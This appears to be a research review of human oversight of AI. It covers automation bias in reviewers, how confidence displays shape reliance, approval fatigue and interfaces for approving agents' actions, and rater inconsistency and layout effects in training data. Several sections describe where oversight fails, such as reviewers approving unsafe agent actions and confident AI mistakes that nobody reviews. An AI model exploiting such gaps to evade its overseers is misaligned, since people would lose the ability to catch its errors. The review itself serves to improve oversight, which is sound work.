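*Bias in the Loop* tested what happens when rejecting a suggestion takes more effort than accepting it. Its 2,784 participants, recruited through Prolific, each saw ten tables from company reports. Each table came with a suggested figure for greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI". The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they controlled which ones were wrong. Half of the participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one.

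People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics and time spent.

A change in threshold fits the result better than reduced engagement, which is how the researchers describe it. On this reading, people still checked the suggestions but needed more evidence before they objected. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards accuracy were wrong, so someone who accepted everything would have been right only 43% of the time. If the extra work had made people stop checking, accuracy should have fallen.

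A simple calculation shows why they might. Let a correct judgement be worth 1 to the reviewer and a wrong one nothing, and let objecting cost k in extra effort. If the reviewer thinks the suggestion is wrong with probability p, objecting is worth p − k and accepting is worth 1 − p. Objecting is therefore the better choice only when:

p > (1 + k)/2

If objecting takes no extra work, the reviewer objects when the suggestion is more likely wrong than right. If the extra work, k, is 0.2, the reviewer must be 60% sure the suggestion is wrong before objecting. This higher threshold makes sense for the reviewer but is bad for a developer who most wants to catch errors. The researchers suggest having one group identify the wrong suggestions and another correct them.

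Two other changes made no consistent difference. In one, the first three suggestions were either all correct or all incorrect, and people judged the later ones equally well either way. In the other, half of the participants were offered a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and hard to win, and motivation may not have been the main obstacle. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that broke the rules about which figures count.

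Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on AI and automation. The more sceptical ones caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. Scepticism helped partly because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same scepticism might have lowered accuracy. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether reviewing suggestions made people less accurate than judging without them.

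### Checking after seeing the answer

Recchia and colleagues studied reviewers who had time to investigate. In their first study, 192 people on Prolific each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave a probability for each answer, questioned the chatbot GPT-3.5 about it, and then gave a second probability. The researchers had chosen the questions so that GPT-3.5, when asked directly, answered three of the four correctly.

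Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the chatbot and 71% afterwards. This was still significantly below the chatbot's 75%, so they would have done better by copying its answers. They showed some discernment, moving further towards the chatbot's answer when it was right. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% to about 82% when the chatbot was right, and to about 69% when it was wrong.

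Half of the participants first read two arguments by the chatbot, one for each answer. Considering the opposite view is an established remedy for confirmation bias, and these participants moved less towards the chatbot's own answer than the others did. Their overall accuracy wasn't significantly better (73%, compared with 69% for the other group), but they were right more often when the chatbot was wrong, though this comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

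The researchers also read 72 conversations in which the participant answered correctly although the chatbot's own answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the correct answer this time, so the participant only had to believe it. In another 40, the participant got the chatbot to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that such questioning may fail with newer models that stay consistent when they are wrong.

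For the second study, they hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate and then read GPT-4's answer and reasons. They knew that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always (it was right on 75% of the questions). They then gave a new estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate.

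Doing research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. This still happened in a second wave of the study, which paid $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even claims that had no bearing on the final answer. In the penicillin example, confirming the names of the three winners would have made a rater more confident about the year.

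Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but not the only one. On some questions, the easily available information may have misled GPT-4, and it would also mislead people who had never seen GPT-4's answer. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare people who saw GPT-4's answers with people who didn't, on the questions it got wrong. The study included only ten people who worked without AI, which is too few to settle the matter.

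Those ten people were right 73% of the time, about the same as the people who saw GPT-4's answers, but their results varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points among people without AI and 4 among those who saw only GPT-4's answers. Seeing the answers seems to have pulled nearly everyone towards GPT-4's own accuracy, which helped the weakest researchers and may have held back the strongest.

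Half of the 106 participants also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The list may also have added to participants' cognitive load.

### Which help from an AI improves a judgement

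GPT-4's answers in that study gave reviewers a conclusion, reasons and facts all at once. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, varied which of these parts people saw. Their raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web for each sentence, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups of about 72 people saw different parts of this material, and another group worked without help.

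The comparison covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Its verdicts were right for only 60.5% of them, so they were often misleading.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and quotations | 79% correct, up from 71% | No clear effect (64%, compared with 62%) |
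| Verdict | More accurate | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% correct, up from 71% | Less accurate |
| All of these and confidence | 84% correct, up from 71% | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, each with a verdict | No clear effect | No clear effect |

The full explanation helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Because the experiment included unassisted raters, this is good evidence that a proposal can make people judge less accurately than they would on their own. Quotations without a verdict, which left the judgement to the raters, were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. The quotations may also have been useful when the AI's verdict was wrong, since an AI can find the right page and misread it.

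The AI's help became less useful as raters gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. On the 280 difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped, and the complete package with the AI's verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. An interface that helps new raters may therefore make them less accurate a few weeks later, and a single test at a project's launch wouldn't reveal this.

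Opposing arguments did not help the fact-checking raters in Jain and colleagues' study, but they seemed to help participants in Recchia and colleagues' first study when the chatbot was wrong. The procedures differed in several ways. In particular, Recchia and colleagues' participants could go on to question the chatbot, and Jain and colleagues' raters could search the web.

A related method is to show people several possible answers instead of one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people the two answers that GPT-5-mini considered most likely, with a short explanation of each. They used 191 questions on which the model was least confident, in fields including graduate-level science and deception detection. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. Accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the model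 was right and by 5 where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The method therefore mostly led people to adopt the model's correct suggestions and did little to help them catch its mistakes.

### Less effort when the AI is sure

Showing an AI's confidence might also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Next to each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, recalibrated to match how often such statements were true. Participants could look things up, earned more for accurate answers, and were told after each answer whether the statement was true.

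Reviewers spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. Some reduction is reasonable, because checking is worth less when the answer is nearly certain. But spending less time becomes dangerous if the AI's confidence is misplaced, because reviewers then check unexpected errors least closely.

Yet these participants relied on the AI too little. When it put the probability above 69% or below 33%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to participants' overconfidence in what they knew or had found out themselves. Of the statements participants called certainly false, 29% were true.

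A second experiment compared judgements with and without the AI's probabilities.

| | Without the AI's probability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Used outside sources | 69% of statements | 63% |
| Average time per statement | 48 s | 45 s |
| Correct answers | 68.9% | 72.3% |

People put in slightly less effort when they saw the AI's probability, but they were more accurate, because the information helped more than the reduced effort hurt. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the reduced effort lowered accuracy only modestly. Lower effort is therefore poor evidence of worse judgement when reviewers have a well-calibrated AI to rely on.

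In the fact-checking experiment at Google DeepMind, by contrast, a verdict with a confidence score led people to rely on the AI too much. That comparison used only sentences on which the AI was unsure, and the AI's verdict was wrong for about 40% of them. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, people relied too little on an AI that was sure and usually right. Both findings could arise if people give an AI's opinion moderate weight however confident it is. The experiments also differed in other ways, including whether participants learned the correct answers as they went.

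### A changed threshold behind the same accuracy

An AI's proposal can change the kind of mistakes people make without changing how accurate they are. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested this using signal detection theory. Their 290 participants looked at sets of 16 words and decided whether a given theme linked some of them. One group worked alone. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which were right 70% of the time. One of these groups saw only the recommendation, another also saw an explanation, and the third also had tools for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

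The groups didn't differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity (d′), but all three kinds of recommendation changed the criterion (c), the amount of evidence a person needs before saying the theme is present. People who worked alone were very reluctant to say so, with a c of 1.16. A recommendation lowered c by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference, although it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

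If d′ were 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would raise the share of real themes people recognise from 25% to 37%, and the share of false themes they accept from 5% to 9%. In the forensic work that Benk and Miller use as their example, this would mean finding more guilty people and accusing more innocent ones.

Benk and Miller call the change a hidden bias and recommend interfaces that don't shift people's thresholds. But a c of 1.16 is far from neutral. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad and themes are present half the time, a lower threshold would be an improvement. Each person made only ten decisions in each phase, so a modest effect on sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

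### What overseers think their job is

All of these experiments told people exactly what to do with each item, but someone whose job is to "oversee" an AI has to work out what that means. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held workshops with 12 experienced graders, computer scientists and psychologists, in four groups of three. The researchers told them that examination rules required a human overseer, and gave them 82 student answers that an AI had graded, a model solution, and 20 minutes to check whether the grades were right.

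Most of the graders started marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. With less than 15 seconds per answer, they couldn't finish. Afterwards they called the approach inefficient and frustrating, because they had to compare marks on top of doing all the grading. One said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits.

When regrading, a grader who decides on a mark before looking at the AI's is less exposed to anchoring. But regrading saves no labour, which was presumably the reason for using an AI. On reflection, all four groups preferred to check only some of the answers. They suggested checking unusual answers and those given no points or full points, where they expected the AI to be least reliable. One group wanted to look for students whom the AI might have failed unjustly.

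These strategies would catch different errors. A grader who looks only for students failed by mistake will miss marks that are too generous. One participant had concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another was content to look for undeserved failures, reasoning that extra points do students no harm. A university that wants both kinds of error corrected has to tell its overseers so.

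The groups then designed the interface they would have liked. Two of them left out buttons for accepting or rejecting each grade and included only a button to finish the whole task, because deciding on every answer would have drawn them back into grading. One of these groups also separated finding errors from fixing them, which *Bias in the Loop* recommends for a different reason. Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many grading errors anyone found, so we don't yet know whether overseers who check a selection do better than those who try to check everything.

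### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent that asks permission before it acts stops at each prompt until the user approves or rejects the action. Approving lets the work continue, while rejecting may stop it and leave the user waiting longer for the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that these users have to get something done with the agent while also guarding against its mistakes.

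When users face repeated approval prompts, they can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is called approval fatigue. Some of the evidence comes from users' own accounts. A position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which reports no experiment, cites users who describe supervising coding agents as stultifying. Such accounts show that people find the work tedious, but not how many harmful actions they let through.

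In 2026, Jieyu Zhou and four colleagues published a mathematical model of how often people should confirm an agent's progress during a long task. More frequent confirmation interrupts the user more, but it can catch early mistakes before they spoil later steps. The best frequency depends on how carefully people check, which researchers have to measure by observing them.

In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, testers refused the dangerous command less often late in a session. Of the evidence discussed so far, this is the closest to an experiment on approval fatigue. But each session contained only one such command, so the result compares testers who saw it early with testers who saw it late, and people who stay for a long session may differ from those who leave sooner.

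Even if the decline is real, tiredness may not be the cause. After 50 harmless prompts, a user has good reason to believe that dangerous ones are rare, and people who expect few flaws are slower to report them. Approving by default is also a form of satisficing, which boredom can cause long before anyone is tired. A rest break could help distinguish these explanations. If tiredness is the cause, users should refuse more dangerous commands after a break, whereas a break should not change their belief that danger is rare.

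### Four ways to ask for approval

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether people decide better when the prompt gives them more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or denied 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents or purchasing, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set at the start. Many of these actions looked harmless by themselves, and a reviewer could recognise the problem only by knowing what the agent had done earlier.

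The simplest interface showed a short description of the action. The second added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant earlier steps to the action and described their combined effect in one place. It didn't indicate whether that effect broke the rules.

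| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Correct decisions | 68.3% | 73.3% | 77.5% | 80.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0–100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Reviewers approved fewer than half as many unsafe actions with the fourth interface as with the first. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. The fourth interface contains the same facts as the full log, organised differently, and its advantage over the log is uncertain. After adjustment, reviewers' approval rate for unsafe actions was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth interface than with the log, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher.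 Reviewers were also about five seconds faster, though the range for that difference only just excludes zero.

The study reports decisions on both unsafe and legitimate actions, so we can estimate whether reviewers became better at telling them apart or just more willing to refuse. The rough values below count refusals of unsafe actions as hits and refusals of legitimate ones as false alarms.

| | Short description | Exact details | Full log | Combined effect |
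|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| c | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Reviewers with more information were better at telling unsafe actions from legitimate ones, and they were also less lenient. If they had become less lenient without getting better at telling the two apart, they would have approved about 33% of unsafe actions instead of 24%, and refused about 21% of legitimate ones instead of 14%. The calculation pools all the decisions made with each interface, so it ignores differences between people, and the values are imprecise because each interface had only 20 volunteers.

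People made better decisions with the fourth interface, but those decisions took twice as long as ones with a short description, and the workload score was 16 points higher. Over a session of 50 prompts, the extra time adds up to about 14 minutes. The study wasn't designed to measure fatigue, and participants made only twelve decisions in about 20 minutes, so it can't show whether people would keep reading that carefully. A more demanding prompt might tire people sooner, or it might hold their attention better than one that gives them nothing to examine.

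Half of the actions in the study were unsafe, a far higher share than most users will meet. If only 1 action in 100 were unsafe, and reviewers refused safe and unsafe actions at the same rates as in the study, those using the fourth interface would refuse about 14 legitimate actions per 100 requests and catch about three-quarters of the unsafe ones. That is about 18 needless refusals for every unsafe action stopped, and the short description gives almost the same ratio. Users would probably respond by refusing less, which would let more unsafe actions through. Hossain and colleagues also expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

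The fourth interface also didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps. Reviewers compared on the combined statement and the log approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with each. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. A statement of consequences could also be wrong, and a reviewer who trusted it would be open to the automation bias that the interface is meant to reduce. The researchers therefore let reviewers open the events behind each claim, but haven't yet tested whether people notice false claims.

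Asking reviewers less often also protects their attention. Hossain and colleagues propose that software should block clear violations and send uncertain cases to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing. The fact-checking experiments give this approach some support. When Jain and colleagues let their AI decide the sentences it was confident about and had people judge the rest using quotations, accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues also got their best results by leaving the confident cases to the AI. But nobody reviews the AI's confident mistakes. In fact-checking, such a mistake leaves a false statement uncorrected, but an agent might delete files that nobody can recover.

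## What remains after judgements are pooled and used for training

A user usually decides alone whether to approve an agent's action, but developers who train on human judgements usually combine many of them, by voting, averaging, or training a reward model on them all. Combining judgements might make format and framing effects harmless if they make some raters too lenient and others too strict, because these mistakes should cancel out with enough raters.

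That argument makes three assumptions: raters have a settled judgement to report, their errors are independent, and the errors don't lean one way.

### What extra raters can correct

Suppose a chatbot's reply deserves a harm score of 60 out of 100, and the developer treats anything above 50 as harmful. Raters' scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 20. The wording of the question also makes everyone 12 points more lenient, so the scores centre on 48. If the random errors are independent, the typical error of the average of n scores is:

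√(b² + σ²/n)

Here b is the shared bias of 12 points and σ is the random variation of 20.

| Raters | Random error in the average | Total error | Chance of wrongly calling the reply harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 23.3 | 54% |
| 4 | 10 | 15.6 | 58% |
| 25 | 4 | 12.6 | 69% |
| 100 | 2 | 12.2 | 84% |
| 400 | 1 | 12.0 | 98% |

Averaging the judgements of 400 raters removes nearly all of the random error but none of the bias. The averaged verdict is almost always wrong, while a single rater is right nearly half the time.

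Raters can also make the same error about one reply without sharing a bias across all replies. Most may miss the wrong date in the penicillin reply because the prose is fluent, and most may doubt an odd but true statement in another reply. Such errors can cancel out when a developer averages over many replies to compare two models, but adding raters won't correct the verdict on either reply. If raters' errors about a reply have a correlation of ρ, n raters are equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 raters are equivalent to about 9 independent ones, and no number of raters is equivalent to more than 10.

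### Answers without a settled judgement

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to political questions had little relation to their earlier answers. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

A constructed preference is a judgement that someone forms only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who gave the same noncommittal chatbot answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The scores may have differed because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

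A measurement artefact comes from the task or how the rater carried it out, not from the rater's opinion of the item. For example, one rater gave the same reply a score of 47 and later a score of 1. The reply only repeated the user's words, and the rater probably hadn't read it the first time.

Raters who disagree honestly differ from each other, but each gives much the same answer when asked again.

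| | Same question later | Equivalent question in other words | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answer changes without a pattern | Answer changes without a pattern | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Answer may change | Answer often follows the wording | Improve the question |
| Measurement artefact | Depends on the fault | Depends on the fault | Fix the task or screen raters |
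| Honest disagreement | Answer stays similar | Answer stays similar | Keep it |

These tests can't detect raters who interpret a word such as "helpful" differently, because each rater can be perfectly consistent. To find such differences, a developer would have to interview the raters or compare how different groups use the word. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) also warn in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that several causes can produce the same statistical pattern, so a pattern is evidence for a cause but not proof.

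### Inconsistent answers in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' replies. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people on Prolific rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same rater had scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. They found this in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

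Both figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, so raters may have had good reason to score the replies in the other pairs differently. In PluriHarms, many pairs differed in ways that should affect the score, such as how graphic a story the user wanted.

Better evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which a rater scored identical replies from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

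This classification is less certain than the inconsistency. The researchers relied heavily on the content of the exchange. They treated changing scores for a greeting as non-attitudes because they could think of no reason to prefer one polite greeting to another. The rater may instead have been careless. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, but passing one doesn't prove that a rater was careful with everything else.

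PluriHarms also contained three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent. Two of them show why it matters whether errors lean one way.

| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Average, first wording | Average, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for weaknesses in an app | 22% | 48.2 | 49.3 |
| Override a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 24% | 79.6 | 64.7 |

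Individual raters changed their ratings by about the same amount on both requests. For the app, some ratings went up and others went down, so the average hardly moved. For the reactor, most changes went in the same direction, leaving a 15-point gap that adding more raters wouldn't remove. However, the second reactor request mentioned maximising power output, which someone who knows little about reactors might take for ordinary engineering, so the two reactor requests may not have meant the same thing to every rater.

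### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

To see how inconsistency affects pooled verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected for the same number of the rater's scores chosen at random

A ratio well below 1 means the rater gives requests on the same theme much more similar scores than requests in general. A ratio of about 1 means the theme makes no difference.

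The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points, though Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the shift in the mean from removing inconsistent raters.

They also report that removing highly inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests, but this figure seems to be the sum of two separate results. In the simulation, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted a score above 50 as a verdict of "harmful". Compared with drawing from all raters, removing the inconsistent half changed the majority verdict for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and removing the consistent half changed it for 11.

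The verdicts presumably flipped because the remaining raters were stricter, which pushed some requests over the cut-off. Such flips are unusually likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues designed 64% of the requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the verdict. A dataset with more clear-cut cases would probably have fewer flips.

### Whether filtering removes sincere minorities

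A filter based on whether raters give the same answer when asked again should, in principle, keep people who sincerely hold minority views. Someone who finds a joke offensive every time would pass even if everyone else disagreed, whereas a filter based on agreement with the majority would remove them.

Ghafouri and colleagues' measure compares a rater's scores for different requests on the same theme. Suppose two people rate five requests about weapons, ranging from mild to alarming. One gives all five a score of 90, and the other gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The second rater may be following the harm in each request closely, but their scores vary far more within the theme. Comparing with randomly chosen requests corrects for how widely a rater spreads their scores in general, but it doesn't solve this problem. The filter could therefore favour people who judge by topic and remove lenient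 people who attend to detail. This might also explain part of the 13-point gap.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that removing inconsistent raters wouldn't target any particular group, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. But a filter could still remove an opinion. If lenient raters are spread evenly across ages and political parties, their view could disappear without changing the pool's demographics. Traits are also a poor guide to opinions in this dataset. Li and colleagues found that traits by themselves explained only about 2% of the variation in harm scores, although people with more experience of online abuse gave higher scores and male, liberal and more educated raters gave lower ones.

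Even a filter that uses identical items would favour people with strong opinions, since extreme ratings tend to be more stable than middling ones. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that strict filters can discard valid answers. They suggest giving inconsistent raters less weight as an alternative to excluding them, and say it's an open question whether either method produces better reward models.

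Random-utility models offer another reason to keep variable answers. In these models, a person's liking for an option varies around a stable average from one occasion to the next. A rater who chooses reply A over reply B 75% of the time has a weak preference for A, which corresponds to a quality gap of about 1.1 in the Bradley–Terry model. Any one answer is unreliable, but the proportion of answers favouring A can be used to estimate that gap.

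Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences whose variation reflects legitimate considerations. They object that the model can't distinguish such preferences from non-attitudes or from the effects of wording and position. For example, a rater who always clicks the left-hand reply will also choose A 75% of the time if A is on the left in 75% of the pairs. Placing the replies at random lowers that rater's figure to 50%.

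Random answers do limited damage to a comparison. If 40% of raters choose between A and B at random and the rest choose A 80% of the time, A still gets 68% of the choices. A reward model trained on these choices would correctly score A higher but underestimate the quality gap, at 0.75 in log-odds instead of 1.39. So the argument that errors cancel works fairly well for random answers, but not for answers that depend on the task's wording or layout.

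Developers can check for inconsistency fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, 500 repeats add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15–20 repeats per rater, but even that many give only a rough measure of an individual's consistency. A rater who gives the same answer 80% of the time in the long run has about a one-in-five chance of doing so on 11 or fewer of 16 repeats. The repeats are more useful for estimating the consistency of the whole pool.

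### Question order and screen layout

Experiments on hateful tweets show how a layout can push many raters in the same direction. The first, reported in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), varied how people labelled tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither. A presentation of the preliminary results, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describes 1,007 people on Prolific who each labelled 20 tweets. Some chose one of the three labels on a single screen. Others answered a question about hate speech and, if they said no, then one about offensive language. A third group answered the offensive-language question first and saw the hate-speech question only if they said yes.

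Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, give the resulting shares. The last column is what remains after subtracting them from 100%.

| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech first | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language first | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both two-question layouts, the answer that let people skip the second question became more common. Answering yes to the hate speech question ended the task for that tweet in one layout, and answering no to the offensive language question ended it in the other. Survey respondents are known to give false answers to avoid follow-up questions, so satisficing is a plausible explanation. Some people may also have used the first question they saw to register any objection to the tweet.

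The order of the tweets mattered too. Eckman and colleagues report that people labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after a less hateful tweet, but 33% after a more hateful one. This error mostly averages out if each rater sees a different random order, but not if every rater sees the same order, because they then all make the same error.

Kern and colleagues then ran a larger experiment in which nobody could skip a question. They randomly assigned each of 917 people on Prolific to one of five layouts and had them label 3,000 tweets in total. Three people labelled each tweet in each layout, and they could label a tweet as both hateful and offensive.

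| Layout | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

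With two screens per tweet, the order of the questions made little difference. Asking about hate speech first raised its share by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. This supports the idea that people had been avoiding the second question, although the two experiments used different sets of tweets.

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them focus on how the labels differ. Kern and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They suspect that developers use this layout most often because it takes the fewest clicks.

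People who went through all the tweets twice assigned the second label less often than people who assigned that label first. Fatigue is one possible reason. *Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) summarises a later analysis in which raters also became slightly less likely to call tweets hateful or offensive as they worked through the task.

### From labels to trained models

Kern and colleagues used each set of labels to train BERT, an older language model, to recognise hate speech and offensive language. They then compared the five trained versions' predictions on new tweets. The table shows agreement about offensive language, measured with Krippendorff's alpha.

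| Layouts compared | Agreement between majority labels | Agreement between trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Single screen with each of the others | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
| The other four with one another | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |

Training seems to have averaged out much of the random disagreement among labels from the four multi-screen layouts. The model trained on single-screen labels still differed clearly from the rest, as one would expect if that layout had introduced a shared bias. For hate speech, the models also agreed more than the labels did, but the single-screen model didn't stand out.

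The effect on performance was modest. On test tweets labelled in all five layouts, the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 80% for offensive language and from 68% to 70% for hate speech. These figures give equal weight to tweets with and without the label. Models did no better when the test labels came from the layout they had been trained on, whereas the reward models that Bansal and colleagues tested did better when the formats matched. But the layout of the test labels affected the scores, so a developer could mistake a change of layout for a change in the model.

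No layout was clearly best, and there was no answer key for the labels. Kern and colleagues recommend using several layouts in one project. The pooled labels would then be a compromise between the layouts' biases, and the developer could at least see how much the labels differ between layouts.

### Whether AI judges solve the problem

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, tested whether these effects remain when raters are replaced with AI models, which don't get tired or hurry to finish. They had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets. They asked about offensive language and hate speech separately or together, in either order, showed the tweets one at a time or in groups of six, and either did or didn't ask for a confidence score. They ran each of the 12 resulting designs three times.

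The models were very consistent when the design stayed the same, with a median kappa of 0.91 between runs, but a model's median agreement with itself fell to 0.76 when the design changed. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

| Standard deviation between designs, in percentage points | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 | 4.6 |
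| Hate speech | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The figures for people come from Kern and colleagues' five layouts, and those for AI come from the six designs without confidence scores. Half of these AI designs showed six tweets at once and none of the human layouts did, so the comparison is weak evidence that AI models are more sensitive to design than people. It is still good evidence that design affects AI models.

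Testing a design on people also doesn't show how it will affect an AI. Asking both questions together lowered the share of offensive labels by about 6 percentage points among people but raised it by 2.7 points among the AI models. Showing six tweets at once had different effects even among the models, increasing hate-speech labels in three and reducing them in four.

Rerunning an AI judge does little to reveal such errors, since it mostly repeats its earlier answers. Reiter and colleagues calculated how uncertain the share of offensive tweets would be after allowing for each source of variation in turn.

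| Sources of variation included | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | ±1.5 points |
| Also repeated runs | ±1.6 points |
| Also task design | ±11.1 points |
| Also choice of model | ±12.8 points |

A developer who labels more tweets with the same model and design reduces only the first of these. Pooling different models would cancel some errors, but not those the models share. Showing six tweets at once lowered the share of offensive labels by an average of 5.9 points across the seven models. Asking for confidence scores doesn't avoid the problem either, because the request raised that share by 2.3 points.

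The study covered only two subjective labels and left out Claude and Gemini, so other models and tasks may give different results. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) also reports large effects in a study of business texts, where changing the wording or the model shifted AI labels by 12 to 85 percentage points.

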